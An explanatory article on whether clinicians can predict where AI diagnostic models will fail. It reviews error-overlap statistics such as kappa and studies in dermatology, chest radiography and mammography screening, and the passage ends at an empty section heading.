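# Can clinicians anticipate where AI diagnostic models will fail?

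## What it means to anticipate a diagnostic model's errors

A diagnostic model is a trained program that takes a patient's image or record and returns a diagnosis, or a score for one. These programs are most common in medical imaging; according to Knowable Magazine, the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared about 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices by early 2026, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Regulators expect the clinicians who use these programs to catch their mistakes, which is easier if they know beforehand where to look. Anticipating a model's errors means predicting that it will err on a case, or on a kind of case, before seeing its answer. Doctors already have a sense of which cases are hard for doctors, and how well they can anticipate a model's errors depends largely on whether the same cases are hard for the model.

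### From pixels to a diagnosis

A digital image is a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. An image classifier, often a convolutional neural network, passes this grid through many layers of arithmetic. The first layers multiply small patches of the image by sets of weights and add up the results, which gives a high value wherever a patch contains, say, an edge at a certain angle. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier ones, so their values depend on larger and more complex patterns. The last layer combines these values into a single score for the disease. In training, the program scores many images with known diagnoses, and an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to those diagnoses. Nothing in this procedure confines the network to patterns that a doctor would count as signs of disease.

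The score becomes a diagnosis only once someone sets a threshold. The model then classifies every case above the threshold as diseased and every case below it as healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model classifies as diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it classifies as healthy. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

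*Performance of intraoperative artificial intelligence-assisted label-free stimulated Raman histology* evaluates a network that examines tissue samples during brain surgery. At a threshold tumour score of 40, the network correctly classified 185 of 187 tumour samples (a sensitivity of 98.9%) and 53 of 75 tumour-free samples (a specificity of 70.7%). Its AUC was 0.975. A higher threshold would clear more of the tumour-free samples but could miss more tumours. None of these figures helps a surgeon identify which 24 of the 262 samples the network got wrong.

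### Why oversight depends on finding rare errors

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and unexpected performance, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. These duties apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm CMS. The human oversight duty is new for device makers, because the EU's medical device regulation does not specifically require it (*The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*).

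Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object in *Clinician in the loop* that clinician oversight of AI rests on the "fragile assumption" that clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a similar worry, because people monitor automated systems poorly when those systems are highly reliable. Clinicians may therefore grow less vigilant as errors become rarer.

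Whether a clinician's review adds anything also depends on which cases the clinician and the model each get wrong. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gave Knowable Magazine the hypothetical example of a tool that detects 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT scans, where radiologists detect 90%. He expects the radiologist to find some of the nodules that the tool misses. Of 1,000 nodules, the tool would miss 50 and the radiologist 100. With these same detection rates, the radiologist would find about 45 of the tool's 50 misses if the two sets of misses were independent, but none if all 50 were among the 100 she missed.

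### Three kinds of difficulty

A case is intrinsically difficult when the image holds too little information for anyone to diagnose it reliably. A melanoma and a harmless mole may look the same in a photograph, in which case no doctor or program can tell them apart from the photograph alone.

Reader difficulty is how hard a case is for clinicians, who are called "readers" in imaging studies. Researchers measure it by readers' errors, disagreement or own ratings, and these measures can diverge. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, compared people's accuracy on everyday photographs with those people's reported confidence. Among ten randomly sampled images, there were three on which people were equally accurate, but their confidence varied widely across the three. On two of those three, a neural network had low confidence while people's was medium to high.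 Ten images prove little, but they illustrate that an image's difficulty can depend on how it is measured.

A model-specific hard case is one that competent readers find easy but a given model gets wrong. For example, a model might rely on a shortcut to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, such as the chest drain that many treated patients already have. It can then miss a plainly collapsed lung in a patient who has no drain.

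This distinction affects whether a doctor can use her own unease about an image to predict a model's errors. If models failed only on intrinsically hard cases, her unease would be a good warning. If they failed mainly on model-specific hard cases, her unease would be irrelevant and her ease would be misleading. Models can also agree on images that people disagree about. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compared eight networks with the many people who had labelled two public collections of images, one of everyday objects and one of faces. For 50.4% of the object images and 33.5% of the faces, people gave more than one valid label while the networks converged on a single one.

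### Anticipating, recognising and estimating

Bansal and colleagues gave an early formal description of anticipation in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). They represented a user's mental model of an AI system as a function m: x → {T, F}, which assigns "true" to each input x that the user trusts the system to get right and "false" to the others. The function depends only on the case, not on the system's answer. A team with a perfect m could use the system in exactly the cases it gets right. Real users build m from limited experience, and an update to the system can make it outdated.

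Recognising an error differs from anticipating one because the doctor has already seen the model's answer. Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a benign cyst, after which an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious of cancer. The disagreement gives her reason to suspect an error, but nothing in the example gave her reason to expect one before the tool ran. A doctor may therefore recognise errors that she could not have anticipated.

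A clinician can know which scans a tool is likely to get wrong without being able to tell whether a particular answer is wrong. Nina Kottler, a radiologist and chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, told Knowable Magazine that users need to know, for example, that a certain tool will be wrong on 30% of scans if the patient moved in the scanner. A radiologist who knows this can mark a blurred scan as risky in advance. But if the tool then reports no bleeding, she can't tell from the error rate whether that answer is among the wrong 30%. Kottler offered the example to show why it is not enough to tell radiologists that a tool is 95% accurate. Five answers in a hundred will be wrong, and a radiologist can't identify which ones from the overall accuracy.

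People can recognize many of an AI system's individual errors without noticing that its overall accuracy has fallen, according to an experiment by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told them the system was 96% accurate, but lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. In the last block, participants were still right 58% of the time, so they overrode more than half of the system's wrong answers. Yet only 12.5% said afterwards that they had noticed declining reliability, and only 37.5% did so when asked explicitly about changes in the system.

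Even the recognition was weak, since guessing between two options would have given 50%. Half of the participants had to classify each sound themselves before they saw the AI's answer, but this did not help. In the last block they scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the answer first. The first group's unaided classifications did not get worse over the four blocks, so the AI's wrong answers must have led them to abandon diagnoses they had already got right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial with a similar result, in which physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy despite 20 hours of training in AI. This is a practical reason to care about anticipation, because a prediction that a doctor makes before the answer appears is at least not influenced by it.

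### Error overlap and kappa

A clinician with no special knowledge of a model can still use her own sense of a case's difficulty as a guide to the model's errors. How well this works depends on error overlap, the extent to which she and the model err on the same cases, compared with what chance would give. To measure it, Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals record the unaided clinician's diagnosis and the model's diagnosis for the same cases and score both against a reference standard, the diagnosis that counts as true, such as a biopsy result. In each case, both are right, both are wrong, only the clinician is right, or only the model is right. Amoei and colleagues point out that overall accuracy does not show how many cases fall into each of these groups. Of two models that are each right nine times in ten, one may err on the cases clinicians get wrong, while the other may get those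 cases right.

Take an invented example of 1,000 cases, in which a reader and a model make 100 errors each and share 40 of them.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader right | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Reader wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

If the errors were independent, the two would err together on 1% of the cases, or 10 cases. They err together on 40. Some excess over chance is expected when certain cases are intrinsically hard. The same thing happened in a 1986 software experiment that Amoei and colleagues recount, in which 27 independently developed versions of a program failed together substantially more often than independence would predict.

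The usual way to turn such a table into one number is the kappa statistic. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, applied it to the errors of people and neural networks under the name of error consistency. They count how often the two parties are both right or both wrong, here (840 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.88. For independent parties with these accuracies the expected figure is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the two parties achieve:

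κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 0 means the two agree as often as expected by chance, 1 means they are right and wrong on exactly the same cases, and a negative value means they agree less often than expected by chance.

Suppose the reader could flag exactly the 100 cases she gets wrong, which no reader can do. She would flag 40 of the model's 100 errors, and her other 60 flags would fall on cases the model gets right. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proves that when two parties are equally accurate, kappa equals the share of responses one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement. A model would have a kappa of 0.33 if it copied the reader's successes and failures on a third of the cases. If both have an error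 rate of e, the reader's errors include a share κ + (1 − κ)e of the model's. For her flags to catch 90 of the model's 100 errors, kappa would have to be about 0.89.

Kappa needs more careful interpretation when accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high it can go. In Langlotz's example, with error rates of 5% and 10%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.64, and it reaches that value only when the radiologist also misses every nodule the tool misses. Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that its 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2 even with 400 cases, and that the interval is widest for parties who are nearly always right, as good diagnostic models and good readers are.

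Medical papers more often use kappa to measure agreement between readers. Cohen's kappa, the original form, compares two readers' diagnoses of the same cases and estimates chance agreement from how often each reader uses each diagnosis. Fleiss's kappa handles three or more readers by averaging agreement over all pairs of ratings on each case and estimating chance agreement from the pooled frequency of each diagnosis. Neither needs a reference standard, so readers can agree and all be wrong. A low value suggests that readers found the cases difficult, but it gives no information about any model.

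Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures of everyday objects, many of them altered to make recognition harder, for a fifth of a second each. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, kappa between two people averaged 0.331, almost the value in the invented example. Between people and a standard network, ResNet-50, it was 0.068. Networks agreed with one another far more than people did: kappa between ResNet-50 and a network with a different, brain-inspired design was 0.711. Experience with one network's mistakes may therefore help someone predict another network's mistakes better than knowing what they find difficult themselves. Newer models' errors overlap more with people's on some material, with kappa ranging from 0.15 to 0.45 on the distorted photographs of *LAION-C* (2025). When Klein and colleagues put confidence intervals around earlier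 results of this kind, many of the reported differences between models were not statistically significant, but the general gap between people and machines remained.

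## Skin images that both networks and dermatologists misdiagnose

Dermatology offers good evidence that the same images are hard for doctors and neural networks. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) collected skin images that five networks had all misdiagnosed and asked experienced dermatologists to diagnose them. The dermatologists did much worse on these images than on images that all five networks had got right.

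### Images that five networks all get wrong

The images come from ISIC 2019, a public collection of photographs taken through a dermatoscope, an instrument that makes structures beneath the skin's surface easier to see. Each image is labeled with one of eight diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and ordinary moles. Cino and colleagues took five convolutional networks already trained to classify everyday photographs and trained them further on the skin images. Two of them, ResNet-152 and ResNeXt-50, have closely related designs, and the other three (EfficientNet-B4, B5 and B6) are versions of a single design.

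A network may memorize the diagnosis of an image it was trained on, so the researchers used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the collection into five parts, trained each network on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until every part had been the test set. This required 25 trained networks and gave every image five diagnoses from networks that had not been trained on it. Cino and colleagues report in the preprint that the individual networks had balanced accuracies of 79% to 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies in the eight diagnostic classes, so common diagnoses count no more than rare ones.

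The researchers called an image difficult only if all five networks got it wrong, which happened with 823 images. They used a permutation test to estimate how many such images chance would produce. They kept each network's number of errors fixed, distributed those errors over the images at random, and counted the images that all five networks missed. In 100,000 repetitions, the count was usually between 0 and 3 and never came close to 823. Chance produces so few because, roughly, if five networks each missed 15% of images independently, they would all miss the same image only about once in 13,000 images (0.15⁵).

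The networks' errors therefore overlap far more than chance would predict, but this doesn't prove that the images are intrinsically difficult. The networks learned from the same images and have similar designs, so they may rely on the same misleading patterns. Cino and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which fits Geirhos and colleagues' finding that networks' errors overlap more with other networks' errors than with people's. The dermatologists' diagnoses are needed to tell whether the images are also hard for people.

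### How six dermatologists diagnosed the images

Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, diagnosed 270 images on a website. Of these, 190 were difficult and 80 were controls that all five networks had classified correctly. The images appeared in random order without their reference diagnoses. The dermatologists could enlarge them and see relevant patient data, and they chose a diagnosis from a list or selected "Other" if they were uncertain. The researchers used the majority diagnosis for each image. Because six votes can tie, the most experienced dermatologist gave an additional assessment.

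The dermatologists' majority diagnosis matched the reference standard on 66.2% of the control images and 29.6% of the difficult ones. Cohen's kappa between the two fell from 0.61 to 0.08, so on the difficult images the majority diagnosis did little better than assigning the same diagnoses at random. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the difficult images, with Fleiss's kappa falling from 0.456 to 0.275.

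The two groups had different mixes of diagnoses, and melanomas made up a much larger share of the difficult images. This difference does not explain the gap, because the dermatologists did worse on the difficult images in all eight classes.

| Reference diagnosis | Control images diagnosed correctly | Difficult images diagnosed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 9 of 10 | 31 of 58 |
| Mole | 7 of 10 | 7 of 26 |
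| Basal cell carcinoma | 5 of 8 | 0 of 14 |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 5 of 8 | 2 of 11 |
| Actinic keratosis | 3 of 10 | 2 of 16 |
| Benign keratosis | 5 of 10 | 1 of 22 |
| Dermatofibroma | 5 of 8 | 0 of 2 |
| Vascular lesion | 10 of 10 | 2 of 3 |
| All | 49 of 74 | 45 of 152 |

Several of these numbers are very small, and the paper is inconsistent about one of them. Its text mentions only three difficult images of actinic keratosis, but its table of diagnoses contains 16.

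The dermatologists recognised 31 of the 58 melanomas that all five networks had missed, which suggests that a dermatologist's review could catch many of the networks' most dangerous errors. However, they also diagnosed melanoma in 33 of the 94 other difficult lesions. If they had labelled 64 images as melanoma at random, they would have been right about 24 times. Some of the 31 correct diagnoses may therefore have occurred because the dermatologists tended to suspect melanoma when in doubt.

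Cino and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2022 in which physicians saw an AI system's answer before they decided, and were less accurate on images that the AI had misclassified. Part of the drop in accuracy in such trials may be due to the images themselves rather than the AI's wrong answers, because Cino's dermatologists also did badly on images that networks misclassify, even though they saw no AI answers.

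### Wrong labels, blurred images and missing cases

If an image has the wrong reference diagnosis, a network and a dermatologist who both identify the lesion correctly will both be marked wrong. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the diagnosis for 254 of the 823 difficult images, and 245 of those diagnoses came from histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope. They could not trace the source for the other 569, although the collections those images come from also report high rates of histological confirmation. The dermatologists' disagreement is further evidence that wrong labels are not the main explanation. If the images were easy to diagnose but mislabeled, the dermatologists should have agreed with one another on a different diagnosis. Instead, they agreed less than they did on the control images.

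Some labels may still be wrong. On the difficult images, the dermatologists often chose conditions that look quite unlike the reference diagnosis, such as actinic keratosis for a melanoma. A misleading image could cause this, but so could a clerical error in the label. Cino and colleagues do not report how often the dermatologists and the networks gave the same wrong diagnosis, which would be helpful to know.

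Poor image quality is another possible cause of shared errors. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because the images were blurred or otherwise of low quality, and such images were more common in the difficult group. The paper's abstract calls image quality a "primary driver" of the shared failures, but its conclusion says that quality partly explains them and that the reason for them remains an open question. The conclusion fits the data better, because the dermatologists' accuracy on the difficult group fell to 29.6% even though the researchers had removed the flagged images before calculating it.

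A doctor can see that an image is blurred before the model gives its answer, which could help her anticipate some errors. Detecting blur automatically is harder. Cino and colleagues built a blur score from standard image filters, but a threshold that removed 83% of the blurred images also removed 37% of the good ones.

The researchers also left out images on which the dermatologists reached no majority, as well as diagnoses of "Other". Together with the exclusions for poor quality, this removed 38 difficult images and 6 control images. The omitted images probably include some of the most puzzling ones, so the dermatologists' true accuracy on the difficult group was probably even lower. The omissions cannot have created the gap between the groups, because even if the dermatologists had been right on all 38 omitted difficult images and wrong on all 6 omitted control images, their accuracy would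 have been 44% on the difficult group and 61% on the control group.

### What the comparison leaves out

The study's more serious limitation is that it includes only images that every network misdiagnosed and images that every network got right, and none on which the networks differed. This favours the conclusion that networks and dermatologists find the same images difficult, because an image that five networks misdiagnose is more likely to lack the information needed for a diagnosis than an image that only one misdiagnoses.

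A doctor typically works with a single model, which will misdiagnose some images that other networks would have diagnosed correctly. The dermatologists in Cino's study saw no such images. Their errors would probably overlap less with any one network's errors than with the errors all five networks shared, but the study can't show how much less.

Research on everyday photographs has a similar gap. In *Trivial or impossible* (2021), people with no experience of machine learning distinguished images that are easy for networks from images that are "impossible" for them with 81% accuracy, where guessing would have given 50%. But the comparison again left out the images in between, on which one network fails and another succeeds.

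Unlike those participants, the dermatologists only gave diagnoses, and nobody asked them to predict which images an AI system would get wrong. Their results are evidence that dermatologists and networks misdiagnose some of the same images, but they don't show whether any of the dermatologists could have anticipated the networks' errors. A dermatologist can misdiagnose a lesion without finding it difficult, and she can't tell that her colleagues would disagree with her unless someone collects their diagnoses.

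A dermatologist who predicted the networks' errors from her own would raise many false alarms, even if she knew exactly which images she would get wrong. In Cino's study, the majority diagnosis was wrong on 70% of the difficult images but also on 34% of the control images. If she errs at these rates, one image in thirty is difficult, and the rest resemble the control group, she will flag about 14 images that all the networks get right for every one that they all get wrong. This figure is rough because the control group contained about equal numbers of common and rare diagnoses, unlike the patients in a clinic.

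### Disagreement among readers as a warning sign

Hospitals cannot know in advance which images a doctor will misdiagnose, but they can measure how much several readers disagree about an image. On everyday photographs, this kind of disagreement predicts a model's errors to some extent. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) sorted images by how long people took to label them and by how much those labels agreed. Both people and machines were more accurate on the images that people labelled quickly or consistently. However, sorting the images by how difficult they were for machines produced different groups, with different results, so difficulty for people only partly matches difficulty for machines.

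Collecting many readings of every image is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate from the image itself how hard doctors will find it. In *Was that so hard?*, Hannemose and colleagues (2022) sought such estimates for use in teaching, because trainee doctors learn faster when they see easy cases before hard ones. Their method trains a network to represent each image as a point, with images of the same diagnosis close together. An image whose point lies near those of another diagnosis is likely to be hard to distinguish from images with that diagnosis. The researchers checked the estimates against doctors' ratings of their own certainty. Even a good estimate of what doctors find hard may not predict a diagnostic model's errors.

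Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) collected far more readings for *CheXthought*. In total, 501 radiologists and radiology trainees in 71 countries interpreted 50,312 chest X-rays, with up to 36 people reading the same image. The researchers calculated how often readers disagreed about whether a finding was present, and how often three multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in words, disagreed with readers and with one another. The models were GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5, and the researchers caution that newer versions may perform differently.

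The rates were almost the same overall but differed for particular findings. In the table, atelectasis means that part of a lung has lost air, and a pneumothorax is a lung collapsed by air in the space around it.

| Finding | Readers disagree with each other | AI disagrees with readers | AI systems disagree with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| All findings | 31.8% | 32.3% | 33.8% |
| Atelectasis | 30.8% | 38.4% | 52.9% |
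| Pneumothorax | 37.6% | 34.0% | 20.9% |
| Pneumonia | 32.6% | 20.0% | 28.1% |
| Pleural effusion | 29.8% | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| No finding | 26.4% | 44.1% | 24.4% |

Readers disagreed less about "no finding", the label for a normal X-ray, than about anything else in the comparison, yet the AI systems departed from the readers most often on this label. The systems also agreed with one another on it about as well as the readers did. If the readers were right, a hospital that took agreement between several AI systems as a sign of reliability would be wrong here. Across all nine findings that Sharma and colleagues compared, AI and readers disagreed less, if anything, on the findings that divided the readers more (the correlation between the first two columns is about −0.45), although nine findings are too few to establish a trend.

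These rates cannot show whether readers and AI systems have trouble with the same images, because the readers' rates come from 300 images in the new dataset and the AI systems' rates come from 604 X-rays in two other collections.

The ranking of findings by reader disagreement also depends on the measure used. Across the 22,712 images with more than one reading, agreement was highest for pneumothorax, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.92. On the 300 test images, pneumothorax had the highest disagreement rate. The different sets of images may explain part of this reversal, but anyone who wants to use reader disagreement as a warning would first have to decide which measure to trust.

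Sharma and colleagues also trained a model to predict disagreement directly from an X-ray. They suggest that a hospital could send images to a more experienced radiologist when the model predicts high disagreement among readers, and could avoid relying on the AI where it is likely to disagree with readers. On average, the predictions were close to the observed rates. The model predicted 36.0% disagreement among readers, where the observed rate was 31.8%, and 35.1% between the AI and readers, where it was 32.3%. But a model that predicted 36% for every image would match the average just as well. The predictions are useful as a warning only if they are higher for the images that cause disagreement, and close averages don't show that.

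The same dataset gives some indication of how well a reader's doubt tracks her mistakes. Sharma and colleagues checked whether each reader had used cautious phrases such as "cannot exclude", and whether her findings matched the original radiology report. Her confidence was consistent with her agreement in 54.3% of interpretations, meaning that she was either confident and agreed with the report or cautious and disagreed with it. In 23.0%, she was confident but disagreed with the report. Senior radiologists did hardly better than second-year residents. The test is crude, because the original report came from a single radiologist and may itself be wrong. But if a reader's doubt is such a weak guide to her own errors, it will probably be a weak guide to a model's errors too.

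### Model accuracy where radiologists agree

A more direct test compares a model's accuracy on images that divide radiologists with its accuracy on images they agree on. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Five radiologists had labelled each X-ray independently, and their majority vote was the reference standard for each finding. The researchers grouped the X-rays by whether three, four or all five radiologists had voted with the majority, then scored several multimodal models and three other radiologists against that vote.

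Nearly everyone will score worse on the X-rays that radiologists disagreed about, because the reference standard is the majority opinion. If three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart and two do not, another equally good radiologist has about a 60% chance of agreeing with the majority. Elangovan and colleagues calculate that this radiologist's chance of scoring at least 80% on 100 such images is less than 1 in 50,000. A different panel's majority could also have reached the opposite conclusion. A model's low score on these cases therefore partly reflects an unreliable reference standard. Cino's study is less affected by this problem because many of its reference diagnoses came from histology.

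The X-rays on which all five radiologists agreed are more informative. The table gives the accuracy of a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 and then the average accuracy of the three other radiologists. Support devices are objects such as catheters, breathing tubes and pacemakers.

| Finding | 3 of 5 agree (model / radiologists) | 4 of 5 agree (model / radiologists) | 5 of 5 agree (model / radiologists) |
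|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 63% / 66% | 72% / 79% | 91% / 98% |
| Lung opacity | 59% / 62% | 82% / 83% | 89% / 96% |
| Support devices | 62% / 67% | 77% / 90% | 72% / 98% |

For an enlarged heart, disagreement among radiologists would be a useful warning of model error. Judging from the number of X-rays in each group, the model made roughly 122 errors on this finding, only about 15 of them on X-rays that all five radiologists had labelled the same way. For lung opacity, about 30 of 96 errors were on such X-rays.

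The pattern is different for support devices. About 97 of the model's roughly 140 errors were on X-rays where the radiologists were unanimous. GPT-5.1 had the same 72% accuracy on these X-rays, so the problem is not confined to one company's model. The three other radiologists were right 98% of the time, so the cases the models got wrong were hard for the models but not for radiologists. A hospital that double-checked the model only where radiologists disagreed would miss more than two-thirds of the model's errors on this finding.

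## Breast cancers missed by AI and those missed by radiologists

Breast screening programmes keep radiologists' assessments and later learn which women had cancer, so researchers can use their records to find cases that a model gets wrong and radiologists get right, or the reverse. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025), van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues compared 15 cancers that an AI model had missed with 11 that radiologists had missed. The AI-missed cancers were smaller, but the other differences were weak, and larger studies have produced conflicting findings about what AI-missed cancers look like.

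### Twenty-six cancers on which AI and readers differed

Van Winkel and colleagues started with 1,829 mammograms (breast X-ray exams) from six European institutions, which 39 radiologists had read for earlier studies. Between three and 14 radiologists had read each exam, and 421 of the exams came from women with breast cancer. A commercial model, Lunit's Insight MMG, gave each exam a suspicion score from 0 to 100%. On Lunit's advice, the researchers treated a score above 10% as a decision to recall the woman for further tests.

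A cancer counted as AI-missed if the model scored it below 10% and at least one reader would have recalled the woman. It counted as reader-missed if the model scored it at 10% or more and at least one reader would not have recalled her. This rule selected 34 cancers, and 26 remained after exclusions.

Fourteen radiologists from nine countries then described these cancers without knowing which group each belonged to. They recorded what kind of abnormality they saw, how visible it was and how likely it was to be malignant. A separate radiologist measured the lesions.

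| | AI-missed (15 cancers) | Reader-missed (11 cancers) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median size | 9 mm | 21 mm | 0.0014 |
| Median estimated probability of malignancy | 15% | 30% | 0.002 |
| Ratings of "no visible lesion" | 29.0% | 15.6% | 0.001 |
| Ratings of calcifications as the lesion type | 18.1% | 27.3% | 0.396 |
| Ratings of "very likely" malignant | 19.5% | 32.5% | 0.8 |

Van Winkel and colleagues conclude that the AI-missed cancers were smaller, less often calcified and less suspicious. The data best support the difference in size. The difference in calcifications (small calcium deposits) was not significant. The evidence on suspicion is mixed, because the estimated probabilities differed significantly but the share of "very likely" ratings did not. The p-values for the ratings deserve little weight, because they come from tests designed for paired measurements and the two groups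 contain different cancers.

The radiologists also agreed little more than chance would produce on the likelihood of malignancy, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.16 for the AI-missed cancers and 0.05 for the reader-missed ones. A description that 14 radiologists can't agree on would be a poor warning sign even if it differed between the groups.

Some of the difference in size may reflect differences between hospitals, because ten of the 11 cancers missed by readers came from a single centre in Padua, compared with two of the 15 missed by AI.

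### How one dissenting reader decides the group

One radiologist's reading can be enough to class a cancer as AI-missed or reader-missed. Suppose 14 radiologists read a mammogram that contains a cancer. If the model scores the cancer at 5% and 13 of the radiologists see nothing suspicious, it still counts as AI-missed because the fourteenth would have recalled the woman. If the model scores it at 60% and 13 of the radiologists would recall her, it counts as reader-missed because the fourteenth would not.

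The AI-missed group can therefore include cancers that nearly every radiologist missed, and the reader-missed group can include cancers that nearly every radiologist found. This could produce the difference in cancer size between the groups even if the model and the readers found exactly the same cancers difficult. Small, faint cancers would get low scores from the model and enter the AI-missed group if even one reader found them, while large, obvious cancers would get high scores and enter the reader-missed group if even one reader missed them. The study is good evidence that this model gives small cancers low scores, but not that small cancers are harder for the model than for radiologists.

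The small number of discrepant cancers is also puzzling. If three readers each missed 10% of cancers independently, about 114 of the 421 cancers (27%) would be missed by at least one reader. Readers tend to miss the same cancers, which would lower this figure, but a total of 34 discrepant cases of both kinds still seems very low. The researchers may have applied a stricter rule than the one they describe.

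### Size and appearance in larger studies

Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) ran a different commercial model, Vara, on mammograms from the Norwegian screening programme, where two radiologists read every exam (*Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*). Of the 5,977 cancers the radiologists had found, 107 (1.8%) were in the 70% of exams that the model scored as least suspicious.

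These 107 cancers were slightly smaller than the ones the model scored as most suspicious. Among invasive tumours, the median diameter was 10 mm in the low-scoring group and 13 mm in the high-scoring group, but the sizes overlapped heavily. The middle half of tumours measured 8 to 15 mm in the first group and 9 to 18 mm in the second.

The cancers' appearance separated the groups better. The table below shows how often the model missed invasive cancers of each appearance at two thresholds, calculated from the paper's counts. At the lenient threshold, a cancer counts as missed if the model ranked the exam among the least suspicious 70%, and at the strict threshold, among the least suspicious 97%. A spiculated mass has lines radiating from it, an asymmetry is an area of tissue denser than its counterpart in the other breast, and a distortion is tissue that looks pulled out of shape.

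| Appearance | Cancers | Missed, lenient threshold | Missed, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcifications alone | 516 | 1 (0.2%) | 63 (12%) |
| Mass with calcifications | 373 | 2 (0.5%) | 24 (6%) |
| Spiculated mass | 2,021 | 18 (0.9%) | 245 (12%) |
| Other mass | 819 | 26 (3.2%) | 240 (29%) |
| Asymmetry | 709 | 29 (4.1%) | 195 (28%) |
| Distortion | 160 | 7 (4.4%) | 35 (22%) |

At the lenient threshold, the model was about 20 times as likely to miss an asymmetry as to miss calcifications alone, although it missed only one in 24 asymmetries. At the strict threshold, it was about twice as likely. A radiologist therefore needs to know her hospital's threshold to know which cancers a model tends to miss.

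Of the 107 cancers that the model scored low, both radiologists had rated 12 as at least moderately suspicious. These 12 were probably hard for this model in particular, and Hovda and colleagues say the model should most likely have scored them higher.

A German study contradicts the idea that small cancers are a particular weakness of AI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15,356 women whose mammograms were examined independently by two radiologists and a commercial model, Transpara. Together they found 115 cancers, of which the model missed 13. The model found 36 of the 39 invasive cancers of up to about 10 mm, while the average radiologist found 28. It also found 33 of 36 distortions, while the average radiologist found 24.

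The German study compares the model with an average reader on the same cancers, so it avoids the problem with van Winkel's groups. However, it cannot count cancers that both the radiologists and the model missed, and 39 small cancers is a limited sample.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found a size difference like van Winkel's. Cancers missed by AI averaged 10.4 mm, and those missed by at least one of five radiologists averaged 16.2 mm. But they too counted a cancer as reader-missed even if only one radiologist had missed it, and their table contains only eight AI-missed cancers, whereas the model's reported sensitivity of 83.6% would imply about 15.

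### Dense breasts and tumour type

Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram because both look white. Experts recommend watching for it more often than any other trait. In a study of 1,097 invasive cancers in South Korea by Woo, Song and colleagues, the AI missed 154 (14%). According to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, the AI was more likely to miss cancers that were small, in dense tissue or outside the typical glandular area.

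Radiologists judged 95 of the 154 cancers the AI missed to be visible enough to act on. According to AuntMinnie, the AI missed 56 of these because of dense tissue, 22 because of an unusual location, 12 because of distortion and five because of faint, shapeless calcifications. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers the AI missed. Song advises radiologists to look at the AI's output first and then re-examine dense breasts, distortions and the other places where the AI failed.

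EMJ's *MRI method finds breast cancer cases missed by AI* reports that a study of 414 women with breast cancer also linked AI misses to dense tissue. In Europe the pattern was different. All eight cancers that AI missed in Sossavi's study were in breasts in the two less dense of four categories, as were 10 of the 15 in van Winkel's study, where the model itself rated density. Differences in the women or the software version could explain the disagreement, as could chance. The choice of product doesn't fully explain it, since ecancer reports that the Korean researchers used the same one as van Winkel.

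The type of tumour that AI missed more often also varied between studies. The Korean study's AI missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which have hormone receptors, and 14.5% of triple-negative ones, which lack the three receptors that common drugs target. In Germany, the model missed four of 12 triple-negative cancers but only six of 59 in the main luminal group. The average radiologist missed about two of the same 12, but chance could easily explain the difference between the model and the radiologists.

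### Cancers that neither finds

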